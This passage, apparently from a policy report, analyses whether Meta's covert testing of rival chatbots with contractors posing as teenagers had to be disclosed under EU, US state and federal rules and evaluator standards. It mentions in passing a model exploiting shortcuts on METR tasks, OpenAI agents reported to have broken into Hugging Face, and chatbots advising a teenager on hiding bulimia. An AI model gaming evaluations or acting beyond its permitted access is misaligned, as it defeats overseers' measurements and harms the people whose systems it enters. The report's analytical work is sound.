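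Article 78 would limit what the Commission could pass on, because it obliges the Commission and everyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. Meta could argue that its prompts and scores are both. A regulator could therefore know about a secret test for years without the target company learning of it.

### The Code of Practice and other companies' models

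The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, and providers can sign it to show that they meet the AI Act's duties. Google and OpenAI signed it. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The Commission has warned that providers outside the Code may receive more requests for information, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply.

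In the Code's safety and security chapter, signatories promise to have qualified, independent outside evaluators test models with systemic risk. They may skip outside testing if a model is no riskier than one they have already shown to be safe, or if they can't find a suitable evaluator after a proper search.

The Code promises these evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time, but *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Code doesn't specify what this means. The paper proposes three levels of access, from black-box with minimal information to white-box with comprehensive information. Even invited evaluators can get little time; Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

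Charnock and colleagues also discuss testers who can use only the product on sale, as the Cannes contractors did. The product's guardrails may hide what the model can do, and limits on requests can leave testers with too few answers for a statistically sound result. This is a serious weakness in a search for dangerous capabilities, but it matters less for a test like Cannes, which examined the replies a teenager would get with the guardrails on.

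Signatories promise to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to a model after its release. They also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against those evaluators for testing the model and publishing what they find. In return, evaluators must not disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's procedure for reporting flaws, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

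This safe harbour protects evaluators the company has admitted under published criteria, so it would not have protected contractors who posed as teenagers.

The part of the Code closest to Cannes covers "model-independent information", meaning information that does not come from testing the signatory's own model. Signatories are to gather it for their risk assessments, for example through literature reviews, data on past incidents and market analyses of the capabilities of other available models. A signatory may therefore study its rivals' products as part of its safety work, and the Code does not require it to inform those rivals. This measure gives some official support to Meta's claim that comparing chatbots is normal practice, although Meta chose not to sign the Code. The measure does not deal with dummy accounts, and it doesn't support the use of false child accounts.

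Studying the replies of a rival's chatbot can't replace much of a signatory's own testing. The Code lets a signatory do less work on a model that is as safe as a "safe reference model", but only if the signatory has enough insight into the reference model's design and safeguards. The chatbot's replies would not provide that insight.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers frontier developers, meaning those that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of its duties fall on large frontier developers, whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. Meta's revenue is far higher, so all of these duties apply to it if any of its models passes the computing threshold.

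California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes how they manage catastrophic risks, including how they use third parties to assess those risks. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. The law doesn't require developers to hire evaluators, and it sets no rules on evaluators' independence. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

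Cannes falls outside these duties because the framework and the reports concern the developer's own models, and the contractors tested other companies' models. The subject of the tests was also too narrow for SB 53, which defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, certain crimes or cyberattacks by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. Advice to one girl on hiding bulimia falls far short of this definition, even if a chatbot gives similar advice to thousands of others.

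SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements, but only about catastrophic risk from a developer's own models, its management of that risk, or its compliance with its framework. Meta's denial that it trains models on competitor benchmarking is about none of these, so it wouldn't breach SB 53 even if it were false.

The law does let any member of the public report a critical safety incident involving someone else's model to California's Office of Emergency Services. Reporting is voluntary, and it covers only harm from a catastrophic risk, deaths or injuries after a model is stolen or escapes control, and cases where a model dangerously deceives its developer. It would not cover a bad answer to a tester posing as a teenager.

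The whistleblower protections would not have helped the Covalen contractors much either. These protections cover employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents, who may take certain concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or people in the company with the relevant responsibilities. The contractors worked for an outsourcing firm on a different kind of risk, and they spoke to a journalist.

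### California's new rules for auditors

SB 53 leaves developers to judge the quality of the outside evaluators they hire. According to Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, AI evaluation still has no shared definitions of independence or conflict of interest, and many evaluators have commercial relationships with companies they might have to assess. Fathom sponsored one of California's next AI laws. Rumman Chowdhury, who criticised Cannes in WIRED, told Fathom that it was "nearly impossible" to be a purely independent evaluator.

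California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on evaluators on 9 September 2026. One, SB 813, creates the official status of "independent verification organisation" for AI auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Under the signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency must develop the application rules and criteria by 1 January 2028. It must consider how applicants manage conflicts of interest and whether they are free from the control of the companies they assess. An organisation may accept payment from a company it assesses, but only at market rates and never on terms that depend on the result.

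Each designated organisation must send the agency and the legislature a yearly report on its standards and methods, and on relevant changes to its governance and funding. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court can consider an audit under the scheme as evidence, but the audit does not decide the case. GovBuddy's summary still describes a new state commission, which the signed law does not create.

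SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, which promoted it, calls the framework voluntary, and the law explicitly does not require developers to hire such an organisation or undergo an audit to operate in California. It would have placed no duty on Meta or Covalen.

The other law, AB 1405, is stricter. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the state, according to the bill text published by the news organisation CalMatters (*AB 1405*, 2026). Auditors must describe their methods and list the laws they work under, and the state will publish this information. They may not audit their own work, seek a job with the company during the audit, or assign anyone who held a relevant job there in the previous 12 months. The public can report misconduct, and the state agency can remove auditors from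 the register after giving them a chance to respond.

Covalen comes close to meeting AB 1405's definition of an AI auditor, a person or company that "assesses an AI system or model on behalf of a third party", because it assessed three chatbots on behalf of Meta. But most of the duties apply only to covered AI audits, which examine the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Covalen saw the chatbots' replies but not the internal controls at OpenAI, Google or Character.AI.

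A lawyer could still make the argument. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots (those that can serve as a friend or partner) to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. A contractor who sends a rival's chatbot messages expressing such thoughts is, in effect, testing a control that state law requires. Covalen also described Cannes as useful for "compliance". But a court would have to read the definition very broadly to accept the argument, because a tester who sees only replies is not examining internal controls.

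If a court did accept it, Covalen would have to give OpenAI the results of a test of ChatGPT, assuming OpenAI were the auditee. A registered auditor must give "the auditee" a report on the audit's scope, results and limitations, with suggested remedies where appropriate for the deficiencies it found. It must also keep its evidence for at least 10 years.

AB 1405 doesn't define the word, probably because its drafters assumed that the company hiring the auditor is also the company being audited. Meta could avoid the question by using its own employees, who would not be testing on behalf of a third party.

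AB 1405 would also bar a registered auditor from stopping employees from reporting suspected violations to the attorney general, the Labor Commissioner or the state's misconduct website. The former Covalen contractors who spoke to WIRED said they did not have permission to talk. Under AB 1405 they could have gone to those authorities, but only about breaches of the auditing law.

Fathom reports that Chowdhury also thinks lawmakers could greatly help independent evaluators by protecting them legally. SB 53, SB 813 and AB 1405 contain nothing like the EU Code's promise not to retaliate. A tester who breaks a company's terms of service to expose a danger still risks contract claims like those OpenEvidence brought against Pathway.

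### Illinois requires an audit and New York drops one

With SB 315, Illinois became the third state to regulate large AI developers, after California and New York, and the first to require them to hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), from the law firm Skadden. Skadden dates the governor's signature to 6 July 2026, while *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), from the law firm Latham & Watkins, gives 7 July. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start a year later.

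The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same thresholds and the same definition of catastrophic risk as SB 53. Under the act, an auditor checks whether the developer has met its duties to write, publish and follow a safety framework and to report on new models. The auditor must have relevant technical expertise, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. As in SB 813, the auditor's payment cannot depend on the result of the audit.

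The auditor's report must describe any material failures, the developer's internal controls, the audit's methods and any conflicts of interest among the staff involved. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on the premises and forbid copying or note-taking.

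If SB 315 covers Meta, its auditor will get access to whatever material is reasonably necessary to check its compliance. That would include the Cannes spreadsheets only if Meta had used them to assess catastrophic risks from its own models, which is unlikely for prompts about eating disorders and romance. Even then, Meta could redact trade secrets from the published version.

SB 315's ban on financial interests is aimed at auditors that are too close to the company they audit, whereas a competitor would be biased against it. The ban might not apply if a developer hired a rival that owned no part of the developer, although the reference to generally accepted auditing standards would probably rule the rival out. AB 1405 addresses this more directly by excluding auditors with any business or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. These rules protect the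 quality of audits that a developer has agreed to, but do not stop a rival from testing the same model without asking.

New York also considered an audit requirement. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act passed in 2025, and a 2026 amendment repealed and replaced the original text (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) reports that the final version dropped the third-party audit and whistleblower protections. The final version still requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and it exempts academic research.

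New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) explains that the act gives rulemaking power to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services. Like California's SB 53, it requires developers of frontier models to publish safety plans and reports on their own models, so it probably would not have applied to Cannes. The office's rules could add detail about outside evaluators, but a duty to report tests of a competitor's chatbot would go well beyond what the law covers.

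### Questions from the FTC and a promise to the White House

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the American authority most likely to have asked Meta a question that Cannes would help answer. On 11 September 2025, just after the big round ended, it ordered seven companies to explain how their companion chatbots affect children. They included Meta and the three companies whose chatbots Meta had tested: OpenAI, Google's parent Alphabet, and Character.AI.

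The FTC issued the orders under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand written answers for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Among other things, it asked how the companies test products for harm to children before and after release, and how they enforce their age limits.

The FTC's orders concerned each company's own products. Meta would have had to mention Cannes if it had used the rivals' replies to judge or improve how its own chatbot treated teenagers, and if the FTC's questions covered that use. Meta said the testing was meant to make chatbots safe and age-appropriate, so it would have been hard for the company to argue that Cannes was unrelated to the subject of the orders. Meta's answers are not public, and the FTC generally may not publish trade secrets or confidential commercial information.

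The other federal measure is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026, five months after the last known activity on Cannes. According to press reports, including one from the Associated Press, the companies promised to maintain internal controls, hire an external auditor and set up a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary, and a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty.

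Meta, Google and OpenAI signed the accord, but Character.AI did not. The published accounts describe promises about how each company controls its own work, but none to warn other signatories about tests. An external auditor could ask who at Meta approves covert tests of rivals and who receives the results, but the accord would not legally require Meta to answer. The reports also do not mention any duty to share the answers with the companies being tested.

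### Advertising law and claims to be safer than a rival

A company that tests a rival's model and publishes nothing has few duties to explain itself, but it has more if it advertises the result. Under a policy the FTC adopted in the 1980s, American advertisers need a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they publish it. The FTC decides how much evidence is reasonable based on the type of product and claim, the harm if the claim is false, the cost of better evidence, and what experts in the field would expect. An advertiser that mentions test results needs at least the evidence the advertisement claims it has.

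The rule already applies to AI products. In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, a company that advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98 per cent accurate. The FTC said independent testing had found the tool to be 53 per cent accurate on general text. Workado had to stop making accuracy claims without reliable evidence, and it had to keep the evidence for any future claims.

If Meta had advertised its chatbot as "safer for teenagers than ChatGPT", it would have needed proof, and the Cannes spreadsheets might have provided some. But the replies apparently came from single prompts and would soon have been out of date, so a careful advertiser would have run new tests and claimed only what the results supported.

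Competitors can enforce some of these limits. Under the Lanham Act, a US company can sue a rival over false or misleading statements in advertising about either company's products, as Doximity did with OpenEvidence. The company that sues normally has to prove that the statement is false or misleading, which is difficult if it can't see the tests. But if the advertisement cites tests as proof, it can win by showing that the tests don't prove the statement. In such a lawsuit, OpenAI could use discovery to obtain the prompts, the replies and the scoring guide.

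EU law goes further towards disclosure. A 2006 directive allows advertising that compares a product with a competitor's only if the comparison is objective and covers relevant, verifiable features. National courts and authorities can require the advertiser to produce evidence for its factual claims. In *Lidl Belgium v Colruyt* (2006), a case about supermarket prices, the EU's Court of Justice held that when an advertisement does not set out the details of a comparison, the advertiser must tell the public where and how to check them. A company that used secret tests for such an advertisement in the EU would therefore have to disclose the basis of its comparison.

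Meta does not appear to have used the Cannes results in advertising, so it never had to meet these requirements. The law gives a company a reason to keep an unflattering or uncertain comparison private, because the company has to defend its method only if it advertises the result.

### Each rule applied to Cannes

The table assumes that Meta develops a model large enough for the rules on frontier models to apply.

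| Law or agreement | Duty | Start date | Result on the Meta facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Evaluate one's own high-risk general-purpose models and document red teaming | 2 August 2025 | No duty to report tests of rivals' models |
| EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | Answer the Commission's questions and give it access to one's own model | 2 August 2026 | Cannes could come up if it bears on Meta's own compliance; Article 78 would protect confidential details |
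| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Use independent evaluators; gather information beyond one's own model | Voluntary, published July 2025 | Meta did not sign; signatories may study rivals and need not tell them |
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and the extent of outside evaluation | 1 January 2026 | No duty: rivals' models, and harms below the catastrophic threshold |
| California SB 813 | Meet state criteria to become a verification organisation | 1 January 2027; criteria due by 1 January 2028 | No duty, because the scheme is voluntary |
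| California AB 1405 | Register as an auditor, stay independent and report to the auditee | 1 January 2029 | Covalen resembles an "AI auditor", but Cannes was probably not a covered audit |
| Illinois SB 315 | Hire an independent auditor each year and publish the report | 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 | No duty, because the audit covers the developer's own safety framework |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish safety plans and reports; disclose incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 | Probably no duty |
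| FTC inquiry into companion chatbots | Answer questions about effects on children and testing | 11 September 2025 | Possible duty to tell the FTC, depending on how Meta used the results |
| White House accord | Maintain internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee | Signed 29 September 2026; voluntary | No known promise to disclose tests of rivals |
| US and EU advertising law | Hold evidence for claims of superiority; in the EU, make comparisons verifiable | In force throughout Cannes | No duty unless Meta advertised a comparison |

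## What standards and codes of practice require of evaluators

Meta called Cannes "industry-standard practice", but the published parts of its statement cite no standard. Existing standards and codes for testers are voluntary unless a law or contract adopts them, and most deal with testers whom the developer has invited. Two are clearly broad enough to cover a company that tests a competitor: ISO/IEC 17025, a general standard for testing laboratories, and a Canadian government paper on what AI evaluators should share. Neither would have obliged Meta to warn OpenAI, Google or Character.AI.

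The rules specific to AI are also unfinished. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that outside evaluators have no uniform rules and less power than the companies they assess. In June 2026, almost a year after the EU published its Code of Practice, the EU AI Office's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to advise on how independent and qualified outside evaluators should be.

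### Who counts as independent

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI models, has a standard called AEF-1, or "Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations". Transluce's launch notice, *AI Evaluator Forum*, describes the members as leading independent organisations that work in the public interest, while NPR calls the forum an industry group. The forum's chair, Conrad Stosz, works for Transluce, a non-profit laboratory and one of the four evaluators with which OpenAI announced contracts in November 2026.

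Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1 leaves large gaps. He imagines a man who founds an AI company with his sister, gives her his shares and leaves to start an evaluation organisation. Their father, a potential investor in the AI company, funds the evaluation organisation through his charity. While the man is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary. Bak-Coleman says AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers like this one. He adds that the standard can't deal with an evaluator's fear of losing access to the next model.

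The most important gap for secret testing concerns competitors. Bak-Coleman writes that AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose that a competitor owns them, but does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling them. If he is right, a Meta subsidiary might be able to evaluate ChatGPT as an independent third party if it disclosed its owner. However, he was looking for weaknesses, and other clauses might still exclude such a firm. A clause about owners would not apply to Covalen anyway, because Meta was its client, not its owner.

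The AI Evaluator Forum took a firmer position on ownership in its open letter of 18 September 2026, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, which concerns evaluators who work inside a developer. Under its conditions, frontier AI companies should not own or govern these evaluators or have other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on the findings. Meta could not evaluate OpenAI on these terms, and Covalen probably couldn't either, because Meta is its major client. The signatories are asking developers to accept the conditions and cannot enforce them.

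The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) lists "independence of judgment" among the marks of a good assessment but has no clause on conflicts of interest. It allows a developer's own staff to carry out some open-ended assessments if they are independent enough of the teams that built and tested the model. The report came out on 4 August 2025, the month the largest known round of Cannes ended. Meta, Google and OpenAI were all members of the Forum at the time.

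Laboratories use ISO/IEC 17025, a standard from outside AI, to show that they can produce valid results on anything from drinking water to car parts. Under its 2017 edition, a laboratory must not let commercial or financial pressure compromise its impartiality. It must continually look for risks to that impartiality from its owners, finances, contracts and staff, and show how it removes or reduces them. A company's own laboratory can meet the standard. Covalen would have had to treat its dependence on Meta as a risk, but could still have done the work.

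ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, applies to bodies that certify a company's AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures it uses to control its AI. It builds on an older standard for certification bodies, ISO/IEC 17021-1, which bars them from advising a client on the system they certify. Anyone who has given the client such advice must normally stay off its audits for two years. Certification bodies examine how a company manages its AI and don't test how its chatbots respond to users.

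*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), addresses possible bias through disclosure rather than by excluding evaluators. Evaluators should disclose their relationship with the developer so that readers can judge possible bias and decide whether they need further tests. ISED's principles also cover model developers who act as evaluators, so a company could follow this advice when testing a competitor's model, as long as it disclosed that the two compete.

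### What testers should record and report

Government institutes from nine countries and the EU have agreed on a method for automated evaluations, in which software grades the answers. *Best Practice*, a July 2026 document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes the method. It excludes red teaming and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Cannes combined both, so most of the project is outside the document's scope. The document also has no rules on independence, conflicts of interest or the developer's consent.

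The advice on records would still have helped settle what Meta was doing. Evaluators should define what they want to measure before they start, and keep the full inputs and outputs. They should note which version of the model replied, which company ran it, and whether its safeguards were on. The network also describes preregistration, in which testers write down and approve their experiments before working on the model. If Meta preregistered Cannes, it has a dated record of what Cannes was for.

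The network's advice on adjusting prompts also applies to attempts to make a chatbot break its rules. A tester who rewrites a prompt until it works and then reports the success rate on that same prompt will exaggerate how easily the model fails. The network suggests three separate sets of questions: two to five questions for first experiments, 70 to 80 per cent of the total for adjusting the method, and the remaining 20 to 30 per cent, which the tester has not used before, for the reported result.

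The network also recommends comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating any large difference, which may mean that the provider is running a faulty version of the model. This would help covert testers, who can't ask the provider about faults. Meta's contractors could have done it without revealing who they were, although published scores rarely cover the treatment of teenagers.

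OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) adds that a report should state exactly which claim the test supports. To claim that one system outperforms another under the same conditions, the tester should keep the tasks, scoring and budget fixed, including the number of attempts, the computing time and the amount of text the model may produce. If Cannes sent one chatbot each prompt five times and another only once, the first would have had more chances to give a dangerous reply. No public account of Cannes gives the number of attempts.

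OpenAI's own example shows how much such details can change a result. The evaluator METR estimates the length of the longest tasks a model can usually complete, measured by how long they take humans. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after people reviewed the successes and disqualified those in which the model had exploited a shortcut.

The playbook contains no rules on independence, conflicts of interest or the right to publish. It also allows "security or confidentiality concerns" to limit the details that evaluators should report. OpenAI offers evaluators of its own models guidance on getting the best performance and, where needed, records of the model's reasoning, but covert testers get neither.

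ISED goes further than the other AI documents by making openness the default. Evaluators should at least explain the purpose, the method, the exact system tested, the limits of the results and any conflicts of interest. They should also report uncertainty. In ISED's example, a model that answers 83 out of 100 questions correctly has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 74 to 89 per cent. This is roughly the range of scores to expect on similar questions, so a model that answers 87 correctly may be no better.

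The difference between scores of 83% and 87% on 100 questions has a standard error of √(0.83 × 0.17/100 + 0.87 × 0.13/100), or about 5 percentage points, so a 4-point gap could easily be luck. A tester would need about 600 questions to distinguish a gap that size from chance. The Cannes spreadsheet that WIRED saw had at least 239 prompts on sex or romance. If each went once to every chatbot, and the chatbots scored in this range, the tester could detect only gaps of roughly 6 points or more.

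Canada's ISED still recommends withholding dangerous material, techniques that would help people misuse a model, and enough of the test questions to keep them out of future training data. It says the public should get enough information to understand the results, while trusted bodies such as governments can receive more sensitive details under controls. Developers or system owners "may require detailed findings, including vulnerabilities", to make their products safer.

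That last category is the strongest support in these documents for the view that Meta should have reported its findings to OpenAI, Google and Character.AI. It is still weak support for a duty, because ISED is giving advice about reporting, and a company that never reports its results can ignore it. Governments were also recently undecided on the issue. In notes from an earlier discussion in the network, UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, recorded that what evaluators should share "remains an open question".

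ISO/IEC 17025, the world's main standard for laboratories, sets stricter duties, but a laboratory owes them to its customer. The laboratory's report normally has to identify the customer, the item tested, the method and the dates, and give the measurement uncertainty where this matters. The laboratory must keep what it learns confidential unless the customer agrees otherwise, the customer has published it or the law requires disclosure. In a test like Cannes, the customer would be Meta, so a tester could meet the standard while sending its report only to Meta.

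### Whether the developer has to agree

The documents differ on whether evaluators need the consent of the company concerned. The Frontier Model Forum describes assessors whom the developer engages, at the times and to the depth it finds useful. Under ISO/IEC 42006, the auditor needs an enforceable contract with the company, which must open its records and make its staff available. ISO/IEC 17025 does not require the manufacturer's involvement, so a laboratory can test a kettle that its customer bought in a shop. Every test of a chatbot, however, runs on the owner's computers under the owner's terms of service, and complying with a laboratory standard is no defence to breach of contract.

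| Document | Independence and conflicts of interest | Access | Methods and publication | Consent, and tests of a rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1, as Bak-Coleman describes it | Disclose ownership by a competitor; some checks on employment | Cannot stop developers using future access as leverage | His criticism concerns independence | No express ban on control by a competitor |
| AI Evaluator Forum letter | No ownership by frontier companies, no pay tied to findings | Embedded inside the developer | Evaluator has full editorial control; methods, findings and terms are public | Needs consent; rules out rivals |
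| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | No rule | No right to special access | Keep full logs, document settings, report uncertainty | No rule on consent or rivals |
| ISED | Disclose the relationship with the developer | No right to special access | Open by default, with sensitive details withheld | No consent rule; principles extend to developers as evaluators |
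| Frontier Model Forum | Independent judgement; no conflict clause | Minimum information necessary | Document methods and results; keep confidentiality agreements | Developer engages the assessor; no rule for rivals |
| OpenAI playbook | No rule | Guidance and reasoning records for evaluators it supports | State the claim, system, budget and checks, subject to confidentiality | No consent rule; advice on comparing systems fits a rival's test |
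| ISO/IEC 17025 | Identify and reduce risks to impartiality | No right to the manufacturer's information | Full report to the customer, otherwise confidential | Manufacturer's consent unnecessary; a rival can be the customer |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | No consultancy for the same client | Records, premises and staff, by contract | Report to the client; public can check the certificate | Needs consent; covers management systems, not secret tests |

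None of these documents has a rule written for a developer that secretly tests a competitor's models. There is therefore no agreed text against which to check Meta's claim that it followed industry practice, or its critics' claim that it did not. The strongest criticism of Cannes under these documents is that, as far as is publicly known, Meta did not disclose its purpose, method, results or competing interest.

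### Permission and the right to publish

A tester with the developer's permission can see more, but the agreement may limit what the tester can publish. On 13 October 2026 Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what embedded evaluators publish. A month earlier Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". Two people familiar with the talks said that both companies were still seeking strict control as of 5 October. By 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on, according to one of them.

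The companies feared that findings would reveal trade secrets. One source with experience of such dealings told Reuters that outsiders may need the same information to judge a model's risk that a laboratory considers crucial intellectual property. The fear is reasonable, since an evaluator who explains how a model evades oversight may have to describe the oversight. But a company could use the same argument to withhold an embarrassing result, and a reader can't tell which kind of information is missing.

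Anthropic replied that the report did not accurately describe all its discussions. The company said that evaluators it has worked with before control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but that with new firms it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports while establishing a working relationship. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said it redacts confidential information and that evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions.

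Both replies leave the developer some control. Anthropic can approve the reports of new evaluators, who have the least standing to object. OpenAI decides, at least initially, what counts as confidential. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that too much control over an evaluator's access, notes or records can damage the assessment's credibility and independence.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its agreements with outside assessors. Under one excerpt, an assessor may use its work for noncommercial research if it reveals no confidential information without permission and gets OpenAI's written approval before publication. Confidential information includes the outputs of any model that OpenAI has not released by the proposed publication date. An assessor that found a serious fault in an unreleased model would therefore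 need OpenAI's agreement to publish the finding, even if the public would benefit from knowing before the release.

Another excerpt lets researchers include results from a generally available version of a model in non-commercial research without that approval. A third clause makes the terms of the agreement confidential too, so an assessor might be unable to tell readers exactly what it had agreed to leave out. These are illustrative excerpts from 2025, and OpenAI's reply to Reuters suggests that its current approach is looser, or that it no longer applies the same approval clause to everyone.

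A contract that Reuters saw can likewise bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, mistakenly describes the clause as permission to publish without consent.

An inquiry into OpenAI shows how the limits work in practice. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, investigated. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. They got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. OpenAI redacted non-public information from their report, and the two non-profits also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

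METR and Redwood stood by their findings, said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed, and praised the access they eventually received. They also said that their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction were shaped by a worry that developers might stop inviting outsiders after serious incidents. No contract clause can remove that pressure, because an evaluator who expects to need a developer's goodwill again may leave a sentence out without being told to. Rumman Chowdhury similarly told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

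The Center for Countering Digital Hate had no such agreement when it published its ChatGPT results in 2025. OpenAI could not redact them, but the group also had no access to other users' transcripts, unreleased models or OpenAI's staff. The public product was enough for questions such as how ChatGPT answers a 13-year-old, but METR and Redwood could not have reconstructed the agents' attack with only a customer account. Meta was as free to publish as the Center was, so confidentiality towards the target companies can't explain its silence.

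Evaluators have tried to agree on their own terms. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, had signed the forum's letter by the time of the Reuters report. The letter calls for evaluators to control their findings and for companies to help them disclose the conditions of their access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims by developers and report the outcome publicly. Apollo calls its principles a minimal starting point.

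On 16 November 2026 Apollo became one of four evaluators to sign agreements with OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged in September. It is unclear how far the agreements settle who approves publications. The dispute does not appear to have led to a common rule for the industry, so an evaluator's freedom still depends on what it can negotiate.

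### Levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show readers how much an audit can establish. They run from AAL-1, for system audits within a limited period, to AAL-4, for continuous verification that should hold up even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. Without a published level, "independently audited" could refer to either a short engagement or an audit with permanent access.

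AAL-4 offers an alternative to secret accounts like those of Artificial Analysis, because the auditor would have enough continuing access to detect deception. All four levels require the developer's cooperation, since they depend on deep, secure access to non-public information. Cannes would not qualify for any level, however careful its method, because the contractors saw only the chatbots' replies.

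Adan and colleagues' framework of November 2026 examines who is able to evaluate AI models. It discusses access to the model, legal protection for auditors, and institutional legitimacy, meaning whether others accept the evaluator's authority. Earlier research it cites found that these conditions are unevenly spread and that people and organisations from the Global South are consistently underrepresented among evaluators.

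These inequalities affect secret tests as well. Meta could afford hundreds of contractors and a legal defense, whereas a small research group might abandon the same test after a legal threat. But money doesn't make a tester independent under Adan and colleagues' definition, which includes publishing the findings without undue influence, and Meta published none from Cannes. An evaluator whose contract requires the developer's written approval may also fail to meet that definition, depending on how the developer uses its power to refuse.

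## Secret testing under rules: fair housing, Medicaid and mystery shopping

Other fields used covert testing before AI did, and some have written rules for testers who lie about who they are. In the United States, testers pose as tenants to find out whether landlords discriminate, and a 2024 regulation will require states to hire callers who pose as patients. Market researchers in many countries pose as customers, sometimes in the shops of their clients' competitors.

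### Paired tests for housing discrimination

The US Fair Housing Act forbids landlords and estate agents to discriminate by race, religion, sex or certain other characteristics. A landlord who turns away a black applicant rarely gives race as the reason. He is more likely to say that the apartment is taken, and the applicant cannot tell whether that is true.

A paired test can show whether a rental agent lied about which apartments were available. A fair-housing organisation sends two testers, for example a black woman and a white woman, to the same agent a short time apart, with matching stories about their income, job, family and the kind of apartment they want. Each tester separately records which apartments the agent mentioned and the rent and conditions for each, and a coordinator compares the reports. If the agent offered a vacant apartment only to the white tester, race is a likely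 explanation, because the testers' stories matched.

A single paired test can mislead, because someone may have rented the apartment between the two visits. Running many tests reduces that problem. A national study for the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) in 2012 used more than 8,000 paired tests in 28 metropolitan areas. Black renters were told of roughly 11 per cent fewer available homes than the white renters paired with them.

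The same design would work for a chatbot. A tester could send one prompt from two accounts, one registered to a 15-year-old and the other to a 35-year-old, and repeat it several times because replies vary. The difference between the two sets of replies would show the effect of the company's protections for teenagers. No public description of Cannes mentions adult accounts for comparison. If Meta used none, it could see how a rival answered a supposed teenager but not whether the stated age had changed the answer.

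### The right of testers to sue

In 1978 Sylvia Coleman, who was black, and Kent Willis, who was white, tested Havens Realty, a company that owned apartments near Richmond, Virginia. They alleged that Havens repeatedly told Coleman it had no vacancies but told Willis it did. Both sued, although neither had wanted to rent.

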